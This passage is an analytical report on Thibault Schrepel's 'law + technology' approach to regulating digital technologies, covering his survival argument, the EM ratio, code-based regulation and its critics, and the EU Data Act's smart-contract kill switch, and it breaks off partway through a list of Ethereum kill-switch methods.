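# Thibault Schrepel's "Law + Technology" Approach to Regulating Digital Technologies

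## What "law + technology" means and the argument for it

"Law + technology" is an approach to regulating digital technologies that the legal scholar Thibault Schrepel set out in 2021 and 2022. He argues that lawmakers should reduce a technology's harms while preserving its benefits, and should use the technology itself, above all its computer code, as a regulatory tool alongside legal text. He offers this as an alternative to the usual legal approach, which he calls "law & technology" and which treats a technology mainly as a source of harm to correct.

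Schrepel is an associate professor of law at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and an affiliate of CodeX, Stanford University's center for legal informatics. According to his VU Amsterdam staff page, he studies the dynamics and regulation of digital markets. His approach grew out of a study of the legal environment of smart contracts, which the European Parliament wanted and the European Commission asked him to write. The Commission released his report, *Smart contracts and the digital single market* (2021), in October 2021. He presented the general theory in a CodeX working paper, *Law + Technology* (2022), on 19 May 2022, and a journal version, *Law + Technology* (2023), appeared in The Journal of Law and Technology at Texas. The theory generalizes from the case of smart contracts, and two of the three examples that introduce it concern blockchains.

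A blockchain is a digital ledger shared by many computers, with no central repository and usually no bank, company or government in charge. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019), from the US standards agency NIST, describes such ledgers as "tamper evident and tamper resistant", meaning that past entries are hard to alter and others will notice an attempt. A smart contract is a program, usually stored on a blockchain, that carries out a transaction automatically when set conditions are met. For example, it might pay a traveler as soon as a data feed reports a cancelled flight. Immutability means that nobody can change, stop or delete a record or program once it is on the blockchain. This helps the parties to a smart contract, because neither can back out alone and neither has to spend much on monitoring the other. But if the transaction turns out to be illegal, a court cannot stop the program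 either.

### The two approaches

Schrepel traces the usual approach to the Code of Hammurabi of about 1750 BC, under which a farmer who carelessly flooded a neighbor's field with irrigation water had to pay for the loss in corn. The rule treats the irrigation ditch only as a cause of damage. Schrepel acknowledges that modern lawyers often mention the good a technology does, but he complains that they leave it out when they design the remedy. If two rules work equally well against a harm, a regulator who doesn't compare their effects on the technology may pick the one that damages it far more.

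Under law + technology, lawmakers must study how a technology serves the common good before they regulate it, and must use what they learn to choose a remedy. To guide that choice, Schrepel proposes the EM ratio, which compares the harm a measure eliminates with the benefit it maintains. He assumes that law is primarily a social constraint, which works through obligation and sanction, while technology is primarily a technical constraint, which makes an act possible or impossible. He holds that the two achieve more together than apart, so neither should erode the other.

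Schrepel still asks lawmakers to remove harm, which is half of the task, and his list of available measures includes some drastic ones, such as prohibiting anonymous blockchain transactions. He also rejects technological solutionism, the technology critic Evgeny Morozov's term for treating every complex social situation as a problem with a computable solution. He sees a matching vice, legal solutionism, in lawyers who treat every such situation as a problem that a legal rule can solve. He concedes that law must prevail where it conflicts irreconcilably with technology. For example, he says freedom of expression must override the censorship technologies of the Chinese and Russian governments. Since those governments themselves back the censorship, "law" here has to mean something like fundamental rights and the rule of law, not whatever a state enacts.

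Schrepel's approach excludes what he calls "code using law", meaning rules that only help a technology grow by giving investors and developers a stable legal environment. Examples include President Biden's March 2022 order on crypto-assets, which aimed to reinforce American leadership in finance and technology, and the EU AI Act's stated aim of providing legal certainty for investment. In these cases only the technology benefits, whereas Schrepel wants law and technology to benefit each other.

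The approach Schrepel criticizes may not have many practitioners. He admits in a footnote that not all scholars of "law & technology" would recognize themselves in his definition. Albert Sanchez-Graells calls this portrayal a caricature in *Law, technology and broad socio-legal considerations*, a blog post responding to the paper. He argues that Schrepel's advice is familiar without the labels: assess the impact of a rule before adopting it, proceed step by step with immature technologies, and keep restrictions proportionate.

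The history of regulation gives Schrepel some support. In *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, the legal theorist Roger Brownsword (2019) recounts that accident law grew stricter as industry spread, but also came to include immunities for young enterprises so as not to discourage innovation. The benefits of industry were thus shaping legal remedies more than a century before Schrepel wrote. Brownsword also describes regulators who treat technology as a tool. After a drone sighting closed London's Gatwick airport for two days in December 2018, some people called for a wider no-fly zone and others for a technical fix that would prevent drones from flying near airports. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) starts from the idea that every technology carries both opportunities and risks, and that regulation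 does too.

Schrepel offers little evidence for the opposite view. In an earlier essay, *Law and Technology Realism*, he wrote that most current doctrine focuses almost exclusively on the negative side of technology, and pointed to Nick Bostrom, Frank Pasquale and Morozov. Only Pasquale is a law professor. The contrast between "&" and "+" is therefore more convincing as a description of a fault that a particular rule may have than as a description of the whole field.

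### The survival argument

A lawmaker could accept the duty to preserve benefits on ordinary cost-benefit grounds. Schrepel builds a more specific case, about whether people will go on using a technology after lawmakers have regulated it. It runs in four steps:

1. A technology persists among its rivals only because a distinguishing feature lets it create value in a way they cannot.
2. A legal rule that removes this feature, or that changes the surroundings so that nobody can exploit it, takes away the reason to use the technology.
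3. The technology then gives way to others.
4. While it lasted, it served the common good in ways that legal rules cannot.

Lawmakers should therefore preserve the distinguishing feature while they treat the harm.

The first three steps come from biology. The opening chapter of the 2021 report already based the approach on evolutionary theory, and the working paper goes back to Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Schrepel argues that a species survives only if it has unique characteristics that are useful in its environment. It may die out because the environment changes or because humans alter those characteristics. Legal rules can threaten a technology in both ways. Forcing a blockchain to have a single point of access would alter its character, because blockchains are designed so that no one controls entry. Restricting the use of activation functions would likewise alter the character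 of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. These functions are the mathematical operations that turn the signals reaching an artificial neuron into its output. Changing a technology's environment can be just as serious. If a law barred banks from dealing with anyone who used smart contracts, the programs would stay the same, but hardly anybody would have a use for them.

Schrepel takes from complexity science the idea that a rule sets off a chain of responses. His introductory page, *Why complexity?*, defines the field as the study of how small-scale interactions produce large-scale patterns and how those patterns in turn influence the interactions. Applied to law, this means that developers, firms and users react to a new rule. Their reactions change the market, which prompts further reactions, so nobody can predict the final effect from the rule's text alone.

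In *The evolution of economies, technologies, and other institutions*, Schrepel (2024) adds that new technologies are combinations of existing ones, so a rule about one component affects everything that contains it. A rule on blockchain immutability, for example, reaches every application that runs on a blockchain. He concludes that lawmakers should generally regulate uses, or the people and companies involved, rather than technical features. This usefully refines the 2022 argument because it gives a reason for caution that holds even if the regulated component would survive.

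### When harm and value share a source

Not every rule endangers a technology, and Schrepel wants regulators to ask first whether the feature that causes the harm also creates the value.

Often the harmful feature is unconnected to what the technology is good for, so regulators can change, limit or prohibit it without making the technology less useful. Schrepel's example is requiring software that sends personal data to use modern encryption standards, such as SHA-2 or SHA-3, instead of the outdated SHA-0. (These are actually hash functions, which compute a short fingerprint of a piece of data rather than scramble it, but the example still works.) Replacing obsolete cryptography doesn't make a messaging program less useful to the people who choose it. Requiring companies to document the changes they make to a machine-learning model doesn't make the model less useful either.

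Such rules still cost money. Schrepel cites a study by Rebecca Janßen and colleagues of 4.1 million apps in Google's app store, which found that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, drove out about a third of available apps and halved the entry of new ones. He treats such costs as a question of how accessible a technology remains, separate from whether it survives. Survival is a coarse measure because many individual apps disappeared even though the smartphone app as a technology was never in danger.

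In other cases the distinguishing feature itself causes the harm. The same immutability that stops a fraudster from tampering with a smart contract also stops a judge from halting it. Schrepel argues that any effective rule in such cases will put the technology's survival at risk, and that regulators must look for a measure that treats the harm but leaves the technology sufficiently different from its rivals. The size of the risk depends on how many other distinguishing features the technology has.

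Real cases are harder to sort than these examples suggest. Schrepel points to facial recognition, which can discriminate against minorities who are poorly represented in the training data but can also help police identify victims of human trafficking. He says the system's imperfections should be tolerated in this second use if it outperforms humans. But the bias he describes comes from unrepresentative data, which is not what makes facial recognition valuable. By his own test, regulators could demand better data and keep the benefit, which would leave much less to tolerate.

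### How well the premises hold

The claim that a technology persists *only* because of a feature that creates value is the most vulnerable of the four. The best-known objection to it comes from within complexity science. Economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models a market in which people choose between rival technologies, and each technology improves as more people adopt it. Small random events early on can tip the market toward one technology. The economy may then lock into a path that is not necessarily efficient, that nobody could have predicted from supply and demand, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies do not easily change.

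Network effects work in a similar way. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, gives the example of railway gauges, where a railway gains more from a track width when more of the lines it connects with use that width. A gauge can thus persist because it is common, whatever its engineering merits. The premise would still hold if a large body of users counted as a distinguishing feature, but it would then be nearly true by definition and would no longer help a regulator identify which technical features to protect.

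Economists disagree about how often markets lock into inferior technologies. Schrepel cannot easily dismiss the possibility, because he describes himself as an "Arthurian". In his 2024 article, he repeats Arthur's warning that chance may lock in inferior technologies, and accepts that Arthur's work leaves room for legal enforcement to free markets that are stuck with them. He also reports Arthur's view that Darwin's mechanism cannot explain how radically new technologies arise, since they come from combining older ones. The persistence of a technology is therefore weak evidence of its merit, although it would still be unwise to remove its features carelessly.

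The next two steps, from the loss of a feature to the loss of the technology, face the objection that many technologies have flourished under heavy regulation. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper defending the EU AI Act, uses aviation and pharmaceuticals to argue that well-designed regulation is the foundation of innovation and does not hold it back. Schrepel could answer that safety certification does not stop aircraft from flying and drug approval does not stop medicines from working, so neither rule removes what makes the technology worth having.

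Schrepel makes this point about digital rights management, the software locks that kept buyers from playing purchased music files on another computer. He notes that the locks didn't affect the MP3 file's small size or relatively good sound. But they did restrict easy copying, which must also have been a large part of the appeal for many listeners in the years of file sharing. The example shows a weakness in the argument: if a technology survives a strict rule, a defender of the argument can always say afterwards that the rule had missed the distinguishing feature. The claim is testable only if someone names the feature in advance and predicts what will happen without it. Schrepel does this for smart contracts, predicting that users are unlikely to want a version that somebody can stop. He gives reasons for the prediction but no data on what users do.

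The remaining step in the argument links survival to the common good. In Darwin's theory, survival shows that an organism fits its environment, not that it benefits others, and parasites survive very well. A technology likewise persists when it benefits the people who choose it, even if it harms others. Schrepel replies in a footnote that a technology may survive only because it benefits a few individuals while reducing the common good, and that policymakers may then suppress it. In 2024 he put the exception differently, saying that regulators should consider banning technologies that have only adverse effects. These exceptions are sensible, but they change the argument, because a regulator must now judge whether a technology serves the common good before giving weight to its survival.

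Sanchez-Graells finds a related tension in Schrepel's position. Schrepel concedes that law prevails when law and technology conflict irreconcilably, but he closes by saying that a rule which reduces a technology's chances of survival denies one of the approach's two pillars. These claims are consistent if preserving the technology is a default that weightier legal values override. Schrepel would then need to explain when a conflict counts as irreconcilable, but he gives only the censorship example.

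### A hard case: leaded petrol

Leaded petrol, which Schrepel does not discuss, is a good test of his argument because its useful ingredient was also poisonous. According to UN News' *End of leaded fuel use a 'milestone for multilateralism'*, producers began adding tetraethyllead to petrol in 1922 to boost engine performance, and by the 1970s almost all petrol worldwide contained lead. DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* explains that the additive was especially valuable when petrol was poorly refined and low in octane, and so tended to ignite too early in the engine. Refinery workers had died from exposure as early as 1924, and lead in the environment damages children's intelligence. Even so, leaded petrol remained on sale until July 2021, when service stations in Algeria stopped selling it.

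This history is strong evidence against treating survival as a sign of social value. Read literally, neither of Schrepel's exceptions would permit a ban on leaded petrol. It did not have "only adverse effects", because it made engines run better. Nor did it benefit just a few people at everyone else's expense, since millions of ordinary drivers gained from it while they and their children breathed the fumes. His general instruction to preserve the distinguishing feature while treating the harm does not solve the problem either, because reducing the lead reduces both the poison and the octane.

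The approach can still reach the right answer in two ways. The first is through the concession that law prevails, provided that this covers the protection of health as well as rights such as free expression. The second is to define the technology differently. If the technology is leaded petrol, lead is its distinguishing feature and a ban destroys it. If the technology is the petrol engine, lead is a replaceable additive and a ban resembles the rule against obsolete encryption. The second definition fits what happened, since better refining and other additives supplied the octane and cars kept running. A regulator who followed Schrepel's advice to study the benefit first would have had good reason to look for those substitutes early. But the answer depends on how the technology is defined, and Schrepel gives no rule for defining it. The maker of a harmful product has every reason to define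 it as narrowly as possible, around the feature that regulators want to remove.

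## How a regulator would choose between legal text and computer code

A regulator who knows which features of a technology are worth preserving may still have several measures to choose from, each of which removes some of the harm and some of the benefit. Schrepel compares them by the EM ratio, where E is the share of the harm a measure eliminates and M is the share of the benefit it maintains. He thinks regulators use computer code too little and wants them to include it among the measures they compare.

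### The EM ratio

Schrepel gives numbers only in a footnote, where he prefers a measure that removes 70% of the harm and keeps 90% of the benefit to one that removes 70% of the harm and keeps 50% of the benefit. This choice is easy because both measures remove the same share of the harm and the first keeps more of the benefit. But if the first measure is compared with one that removes 90% of the harm and keeps 70% of the benefit, he leaves the choice to the regulator's preferences.

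Schrepel's EM ratio is really a way of comparing measures in pairs. Dividing E by M in the easy case gives about 0.78 for the better measure (70/90) and 1.4 for the worse one (70/50), so a regulator who chose the higher figure would destroy more of the benefit without gaining any protection. A regulator can use the comparison to eliminate a measure only if another is at least as good on both counts and better on one. It cannot settle the harder cases, where the measure that protects more also destroys more of the benefit.

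Percentages also don't show the size of the stakes. In an example invented for this report, measure A removes 70% of the harm and keeps 90% of the benefit, while measure B removes 90% of the harm and keeps 70% of the benefit. Suppose harm and benefit can be counted in the same units, and the technology produces 100 units of harm and 20 of benefit. Measure A leaves 30 units of harm and 18 of benefit, a net loss of 12. Measure B leaves 10 units of harm and 14 of benefit, a net gain of 4. The table repeats the calculation for a technology with the opposite stakes, and adds the options of doing nothing and banning the technology.

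| Option | Net result with harm 100, benefit 20 | Net result with harm 20, benefit 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No measure | −80 | +80 |
| A: removes 70% of harm, keeps 90% of benefit | −12 | +84 |
| B: removes 90% of harm, keeps 70% of benefit | +4 | +68 |
| Complete ban | 0 | 0 |

The percentages are the same in both columns, but the better measure differs. A is worse than a ban for the harmful technology, and B is worse than doing nothing for the beneficial one. A regulator therefore needs to know the total harm and benefit, which the EM ratio leaves out.

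This approach requires measuring both a technology's survival and the harm it causes. Schrepel suggests tracking survival through adoption curves, outside investment and patent filings. These indicate whether users and investors want the technology, but harmful products can also be widely adopted, as leaded petrol was for decades. Harm is even harder to measure when the people who cause it hide it. Schrepel cites an estimate that a cartel has a 13% to 17% chance of being detected each year, but this covers only cartels that authorities eventually caught. A regulator who doesn't know how many cartels exist cannot tell whether a measure has eliminated 70% of them. Schrepel leaves it to future researchers to build a database of regulations with the EM ratio of each.

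In *Law, technology and broad socio-legal considerations*, Sanchez-Graells objects that the EM ratio is simply a proportionality assessment, and that such assessments can almost never be reduced to numbers. He adds that effects on different legal values, some of which constitutions specifically protect, cannot be compared directly, and that the ratio obscures this. This is a good objection to treating the ratio as a formula. The invented example works only because it assumes a common unit, and there is no obvious unit for comparing a wrongful arrest with a faster police investigation. The ratio is more defensible as a way to make regulators write down what the technology's users would lose under each option and discard options that are plainly worse.

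### Law alone, code alone, or both

Schrepel sorts the available measures into three groups. The first uses only law written in natural language, and he places the GDPR and the EU AI Act in this group. The second uses only code, and the third combines the two.

The idea behind the second family comes from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who argued in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* (2000) that software and hardware regulate what people do online, whether or not a government takes part. He gave the example of a website that admits only adults. One design lets visitors prove their age without revealing anything else, while another also discloses their name, address and citizenship. Whoever chooses the design decides how much privacy visitors have. Lessig concluded that the public should have a role in such choices, because otherwise programmers and their employers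 will make them alone.

Schrepel distinguishes this from the much stronger claim that whatever code permits is lawful. Some people used that claim to defend the attacker who drained The DAO, a blockchain investment fund, in 2016. Schrepel often prefers the third family, which he divides into "code as law" and "law as code".

Code as law means using software to make people comply with a legal rule. Digital rights management on music files, for example, enforces copyright. Law as code means translating a legal rule into a form that a computer can apply to a particular case. Tax software does this when it calculates what someone owes. A program can combine the two by calculating the tax and then transferring the money to the tax authority.

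Either method can be more or less coercive. When someone tries to play a music file on another computer, the software could display a warning about the penalty for infringement or refuse to play the file. A warning lets more unlawful acts go ahead (false negatives), while a refusal blocks more lawful ones (false positives), such as when a buyer has replaced an old computer. Similarly, tax software could show its result to an official or act on it immediately. The official takes time and makes mistakes, but can also catch the software's errors before anyone loses money.

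Schrepel stretches code as law to include "indirect" translations, such as streaming services that reduce piracy. But Spotify and Netflix offered people a convenient alternative to breaking copyright law, which isn't the same as translating that law into code. If code as law covers any technology that reduces lawbreaking, a regulator can no longer use the category to decide what to do.

### The procedure

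Schrepel's procedure for regulators has roughly six steps. This section illustrates them with a video-sharing site where some users upload films without permission. Schrepel mentions YouTube's copyright controls but does not apply the steps to them.

1. **Identify the benefits.** Regulators study the technology's distinguishing features, how people govern it, and improvements that researchers foresee. On the video site, anyone can publish immediately without asking permission.
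2. **Check whether the harm and the benefit share a feature.** Here they do, since open uploading serves amateurs and pirates alike.
3. **Choose a rule or a standard.** A rule says in advance what is illegal, for example by banning clips of more than 30 seconds from someone else's film. A standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care against piracy, leaves the details for later interpretation. Schrepel thinks standards endanger a technology less but work less well against a specific problem.
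4. **Set the level of coercion.** The site could warn the uploader or block the upload. Schrepel expects regulators to use more coercion when they are more confident that the rule is accurate.
5. **Decide whether a human stands between the code's output and its execution.** The software could flag a video for a reviewer or delete it automatically.
6. **Measure the effects and revise.** Regulators check how well the measure works and what it does to the technology, and then adjust the earlier choices. Schrepel thinks code suits this step because regulators can change it and immediately measure the result.

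The fourth and fifth steps depend on how confident regulators are in a rule's accuracy, which could mean confidence that the software applies the rule correctly or that the rule itself is right. Schrepel does not distinguish between the two when he suggests that confident regulators might require driverless cars to be programmed with solutions to the trolley problem, the question of whom to sacrifice when somebody must die. Even if engineers programmed an answer perfectly, people would still disagree about whether it was right.

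### Three reasons for using code, and three limits

Schrepel's most important reason for combining law and code is that it forces lawyers and programmers to work together. He believes programmers would stop lawmakers from imposing duties that are technically unworkable or damage a technology. One of his examples is requiring messaging services to work with one another, which he says would create security problems.

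But working together doesn't guarantee that each side can check the other's work. *Catala* (2021), which introduces a programming language for law, describes a small trial in which French lawyers read a program that implemented part of the US tax code and contained a deliberate bug. Seven lawyers said they could certify that the program did exactly what the law required, but only two of them found the bug. The researchers considered this encouraging after a two-hour crash course, but it matters more to a regulator that the other five would have approved faulty code.

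Cooperation also gives influence to whoever employs the programmers. Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, warn that fast technological change stretches regulators' expertise, and that large companies can draw regulators into a cooperative relationship that compromises their authority. They discuss regulation through code in general, not Schrepel's work, but their warning applies to his first reason. For example, a company's engineers may say a rule is technically impossible when it is only expensive to implement.

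His second reason is that code executes automatically. A written ban on sharing copyrighted material deters people only if someone is likely to catch them, whereas software can prevent the sharing. Schrepel points out that Instagram and YouTube use such software and that legal content is thriving. However, a study he cites by João Quintais and Joost Poort attributes the decline of piracy to affordable legal content rather than to enforcement, so his evidence doesn't show that blocking software caused the decline.

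The third reason is that code can support very fine-grained rules. A program can work through a long decision tree, and machine learning can help officials analyze past cases or simulate the effects of a merger. This reason conflicts with the first limit Schrepel admits, which is that some machine-learning systems are opaque and make it hard to hold anyone accountable. The most fine-grained rules may therefore be impossible to explain to the people they affect.

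The second limit is that some rules are hard to translate into code, and recent tests of using AI to do it have had mixed results. In *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025), researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn 13 US state data breach laws into Python code, with high correctness scores. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, got weaker results in planning law, which is one of Schrepel's examples of law as code. He asked GPT-5.1 to recreate 95 decision models that the Dutch government uses to tell people whether they need a permit. On average, its versions matched the official answers in only 51% to 53% of test scenarios. Graus had turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning, and stronger models have appeared since, so this is a poor guide to what AI can do now. But it does show that a program can run smoothly and still give many wrong legal answers.

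A more lasting difficulty is deciding what counts as the right answer for the code to give. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, coded the Korean rules that determine whether a company is a small or medium enterprise, and compared the results with 10,901 annual disclosures by listed companies. The code matched 83% to 86% of them. Adding a transitional provision, which let some companies keep their old status until March 2018, raised the match to between 89% and 90%. The provision was outside the main text of the statute, so a programmer could have missed it. Bae also had to choose between two readings of what happened after that date. The disclosures matched his reading in 130 of the 189 cases where the choice mattered. This supports his reading but doesn't settle what the law means, since companies can also misread it. He warns that researchers who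 grade legal code against their own interpretation can overstate how well it works.

The third limit Schrepel identifies is that code repeats its errors at scale. This can happen even with a good EM ratio. To take an invented example, suppose users upload a million videos to a site and 1% of them infringe copyright. Software blocks 90% of the infringing videos and 1% of the lawful ones. If every video counts equally, the measure removes 90% of the harm and keeps 99% of the benefit. But it blocks 9,000 infringing videos and 9,900 lawful ones, so more than half of the blocked videos are lawful. Whether that is acceptable depends largely on how easily the people who uploaded them can get the decision reversed.

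### The rule-of-law objection

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt makes such challenges central to her case against what she calls code-driven law, the general practice of expressing legal norms in code. *Code-Driven Law* (Hildebrandt, 2020) predates Schrepel's working paper and does not name him.

Hildebrandt argues that under the rule of law, neither the legislature nor the administration has the final say on what a law means, because people can challenge its interpretation in an independent court. Written law makes this possible because words such as "reasonable" and "good faith" are open to argument. Programmers, however, must remove ambiguity before a computer can apply a rule. When the code executes itself, enacting, interpreting and applying the law become a single act. She says this "freezes the future", because the programmers fixed the rule's meaning before they knew what circumstances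 would arise.

The limits Schrepel admits address only part of this objection. He treats untranslatable rules and repeated errors as problems of accuracy, which better code might reduce. Hildebrandt is concerned with who decides and whether anyone can challenge the decision, so her objection would remain even if the code were usually right. In the Korean case, for example, anyone who codes the disputed provision must choose one reading, and if the program then executes automatically, that choice takes effect before a court has considered it.

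Schrepel could reply that his fifth step allows for a human decision-maker. But Hildebrandt questions whether a decision is really human if the official doesn't understand the software's output or lacks the power to depart from it. Schrepel himself cites Ben Green's work on the limits of human oversight, in which Green argues for oversight by institutions instead.

The objection is much weaker against modest uses of code. Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, places "rules as code" projects on a spectrum that runs from digital labels, which make legal documents easier to search, to self-enforcing laws that a legislature issues as code. He finds that some projects could strengthen legal protection and that the vast majority do not aim to produce self-enforcing laws of this kind. Diver does not discuss Schrepel's proposal, but his spectrum fits Schrepel's degrees of coercion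 well. A tax calculator that leaves people free to dispute its answer raises few of Hildebrandt's concerns, while one that takes the money directly from their bank accounts raises most of them.

Private code also raises a problem of legitimacy. In *Digisprudence*, which Schrepel cites, Diver (2022) argues that companies shape people's behavior through software without following the standards that bind democratic lawmakers. He wants designers to meet such standards before they release the code. His argument is relevant to Schrepel's examples of Instagram and YouTube, where the companies decide how to interpret copyright law in their software.

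A more drastic fear is that code will replace law. Ződi and Bódig consider this unlikely, and use Roger Brownsword's example of golf carts to explain why. A club might first penalize players who drive off the path, and later buy carts that use satellite positioning to stay on it. The players then have no rule to obey or break, but the law can still regulate the people who design and control the carts. This supports Schrepel's view that law and code can work together. It is less reassuring about contestability, because Ződi and Bódig accept that courts lose some influence over how the law develops when code prevents violations and the disputes that would follow.

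Hildebrandt's alternative is "legal protection by design", which means building safeguards into computer systems from the start. At a minimum, she wants people to have an effective right to appeal against automated decisions, a meaningful explanation of the system's logic and a legal justification from whoever uses it. An independent court must be able to hear claims that these rights were violated. None of Schrepel's six steps requires any of this. He could add these safeguards to the fifth step without abandoning his approach, but appeals would slow enforcement, and speed is one of his main reasons for using code.

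## Smart contracts: the European Commission report and the kill switch

Smart contracts are the part of Schrepel's work that comes closest to a practical test. He first applied law + technology to them, and the EU later passed a rule about them that he had warned would endanger the technology.

### The 2021 study

Smart contracts could make transactions in Europe smoother, but they could also fragment the single market, in which companies trade across the EU under common rules. In *A report for the European Commission on smart contracts*, his *Network Law Review* summary of the study that the European Parliament requested, Schrepel says he used 20 proposals to look for ways of preserving both smoother transactions and the single market. In the proposals, he identifies regulations to change, suggests new ones and shows how technology such as AI could help consumers.

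In his 2022 paper, Schrepel gives two examples of how software could protect people who sign contracts, even if they don't know the relevant legal rules. A program could help them draft an insurance contract that complies with the law. Or, if the law required every property sale to include a withdrawal clause, a storage platform could refuse to register a contract without one.

Casolari, Taddeo and colleagues (2023) argue in *How to Improve Smart Contracts in the European Union Data Act* that if EU law does not settle how smart contracts fit into national legal systems, each member state will have to work it out alone, and the law could fragment because they may reach different answers. The UK's Law Commission concluded in 2021 that the law of England and Wales could accommodate smart legal contracts without new legislation. Casolari and colleagues suggest that the European Commission could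 follow this model and explain how smart contracts would interact with each national system.

### Immutability and The DAO

Schrepel sees value in the immutability of both the ledger's record of past transactions and the programs that run on it. An unchangeable program protects the parties from each other. It also helps prevent corruption, because nobody can maliciously alter the terms later. A permanent record preserves evidence. For example, if an AI system that runs on a blockchain malfunctions, the company operating it cannot delete the entries that would explain why.

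Immutability can prevent courts from stopping illegal programs, and it also causes other harms. For example, a payment sent to the wrong address stays on the record.

The DAO, a blockchain investment fund attacked in 2016, shows how the rigidity of smart contracts can protect investors from a fund's creators but also protect an attacker. The fund's creators could not quietly rewrite the terms of the program that held investors' money. But a flaw in the code let one user extract more than 3.6 million ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, then worth about $50 million. According to Casolari and colleagues, this was a third of the money the fund had raised. A letter signed "The Attacker", which Schrepel quotes, claimed that the withdrawal merely used a feature of the code, as the contract's terms allowed.

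Ethereum's users then adopted a "hard fork", a radical change to the network's protocol, which invalidated the transaction and restored almost the entire sum, even though immutability was supposed to prevent such a reversal. Some users refused and continued with the unaltered ledger, now known as Ethereum Classic. Confidence in Ethereum survived, although the attacker had predicted in the letter that a fork would "permanently and irrevocably ruin all confidence" in it. By Schrepel's figures, the amount of ether taken in the attack was worth about $9.65 billion in 2022, more than 190 times its value at the time. The altered chain also became far larger than Ethereum Classic.

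This counts against any claim that a blockchain must be strictly immutable to survive. It is weaker evidence about kill switches, because the price of ether rose for many reasons and a single emergency decision by a whole network is very different from a permanent power held by one person. The reversal fits better with what Schrepel calls "practical immutability", in which immutability is the rule and alteration the exception. Such a remedy is also limited to spectacular thefts, since someone who sends $500 to the wrong address cannot expect thousands of strangers to change the network's rules.

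### The draft Data Act

The Commission proposed the Data Act in February 2022 to give people and companies more control over data, including data that connected devices generate. It hoped smart contracts would make data transfers easier. For example, a farmer might agree to share a tractor's sensor readings with a repair company, and a program could release them as soon as the company paid.

Article 30 of the draft set four requirements for smart contracts that make data available: robustness, safe termination and interruption, data archiving and continuity, and access control. The termination requirement, which became known as the "kill switch", called for a mechanism "to terminate the continued execution of transactions".

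PYMNTS's *EU Data Law Proposal Could Radically Change Blockchain Smart Contracts* reports that two days after the proposal was published, Schrepel called it "absolutely huge" and controversial. According to The Block's *In new Data Act, the European Commission aims for more control*, he thought it particularly threatened oracles, which supply smart contracts with outside information such as news of a cancelled flight.

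By May 2022, Schrepel had found an ambiguity in the draft, which could mean either that contracts with a kill switch would be presumed legal or that contracts without one would be illegal. He also argued that a mandatory switch would penalize contracts already on a blockchain. He acknowledged in a footnote that Article 30 applied only to contracts that automate data sharing, but his main text treated it as a threat to the survival of smart contracts in general. A rule about data sharing would not stop people from using smart contracts for loans or insurance, unless its definitions were loose enough to cover those uses.

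### Schrepel's objections of March 2023

The European Parliament voted on its version of the Data Act on 14 March 2023. Schrepel objected on Twitter the same day, according to *Thibault Schrepel on Smart Contracts in the EU*, a notice from the International Center for Law & Economics. He argued that Article 30 made altering smart contracts the rule when it should be the exception, and so endangered them "to an extent that no one can predict".

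This objection has some force, although people who can stop a program will not necessarily do so often. With an immutable contract, the parties need to trust only the code, whereas a kill switch makes them also depend on whoever controls it. The switch's effect on the technology therefore depends on who that is and when they may use it.

Schrepel also objected that the draft left unclear who could terminate a smart contract. ICLE quotes him asking whether the contract's creator, public authorities or the courts could do so. He recommended that, if Parliament kept the article, it should at least specify that only the creator could terminate the contract.

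Schrepel's solution, a kill switch that only the contract's creator can use, would damage the immutability he wants to protect. If a seller creates the contract and the price then moves against them, the switch lets them back out alone, which immutability is supposed to prevent. A court would also have no direct way to stop an illegal contract whose creator is anonymous or refuses to cooperate. Requiring the consent of both parties, or a court order, would preserve more of the benefit of immutability.

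Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible for the legislation, wanted common basic requirements so that smart contracts could work together on a large scale. CoinDesk's *EU Parliament’s Smart Contract Plans Limit Standard-Setting Promise, EU Commissioner Says* (2023) reports his warning that Parliament's version might limit the EU's ability to set standards. Rapolas Lakavicius, a Commission policy officer, was less worried. The news site BeInCrypto quotes his reply that most smart contract implementations already offered a way to stop a faulty program.

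If Lakavicius was right, many users already use stoppable contracts, which casts doubt on Schrepel's prediction that users are unlikely to want them. But Lakavicius gave no figures in the quoted reply. A mandatory switch would also take away the option of an unstoppable contract, which a voluntary switch leaves open.

### What the adopted rule covers

The final Data Act moved the rules on smart contracts to Article 36. According to *The Digital Omnibus proposal*, a commentary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, they apply to vendors of applications that use smart contracts and to people whose activities involve deploying smart contracts for others. In both cases, the rules cover contracts that execute a data-sharing agreement. Such a contract must include a mechanism for safe termination or interruption and be consistent with the agreement it executes.

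Some press coverage made the rule sound much broader than it is. The title of a crypto.news opinion article, *European Union’s Data Act effectively outlaws true smart contracts*, misdescribes the law. A smart contract that lends money or exchanges one cryptocurrency for another falls outside Article 36 unless it also executes an agreement to share data. The article also treats the kill switch as an attack on the principle that nobody can alter a blockchain's history, but stopping a program changes what it will do next and leaves past transactions on the record.

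The title is more accurate for the contracts that Article 36 does cover, since a vendor cannot comply if nobody can stop its program. It is also unclear which contracts Article 36 covers. BeInCrypto reports that Schrepel found the phrase "smart contracts for data sharing" too vague in 2023, and the Commission later acknowledged similar complaints from industry.

### Can developers build a kill switch?

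Seneviratne (2024), in *The Feasibility of a Smart Contract "Kill Switch"*, examined nine blockchains and concluded that all could support the Data Act's requirement in some way. Hyperledger Fabric and Corda, which mainly serve businesses, give administrators control over smart contracts. Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain, Cardano and Solana have no external mechanism for stopping a smart contract, so its developer must build one in beforehand.

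Seneviratne describes three main methods for Ethereum:

- **Self-destruction.** A built-in function used to remove a program from the blockchain. Seneviratne warned that its future was uncertain, and an Ethereum upgrade in March 2024 largely disabled it. The function still sends out the ether that a program holds, but it now leaves the code in place unless the program was created in the same transaction. Developers can therefore no longer rely on it as a kill switch.
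- **Pausing.** The program contains a setting that somebody with the right authority can switch to disable its sensitive operations, for example while developers fix a bug.
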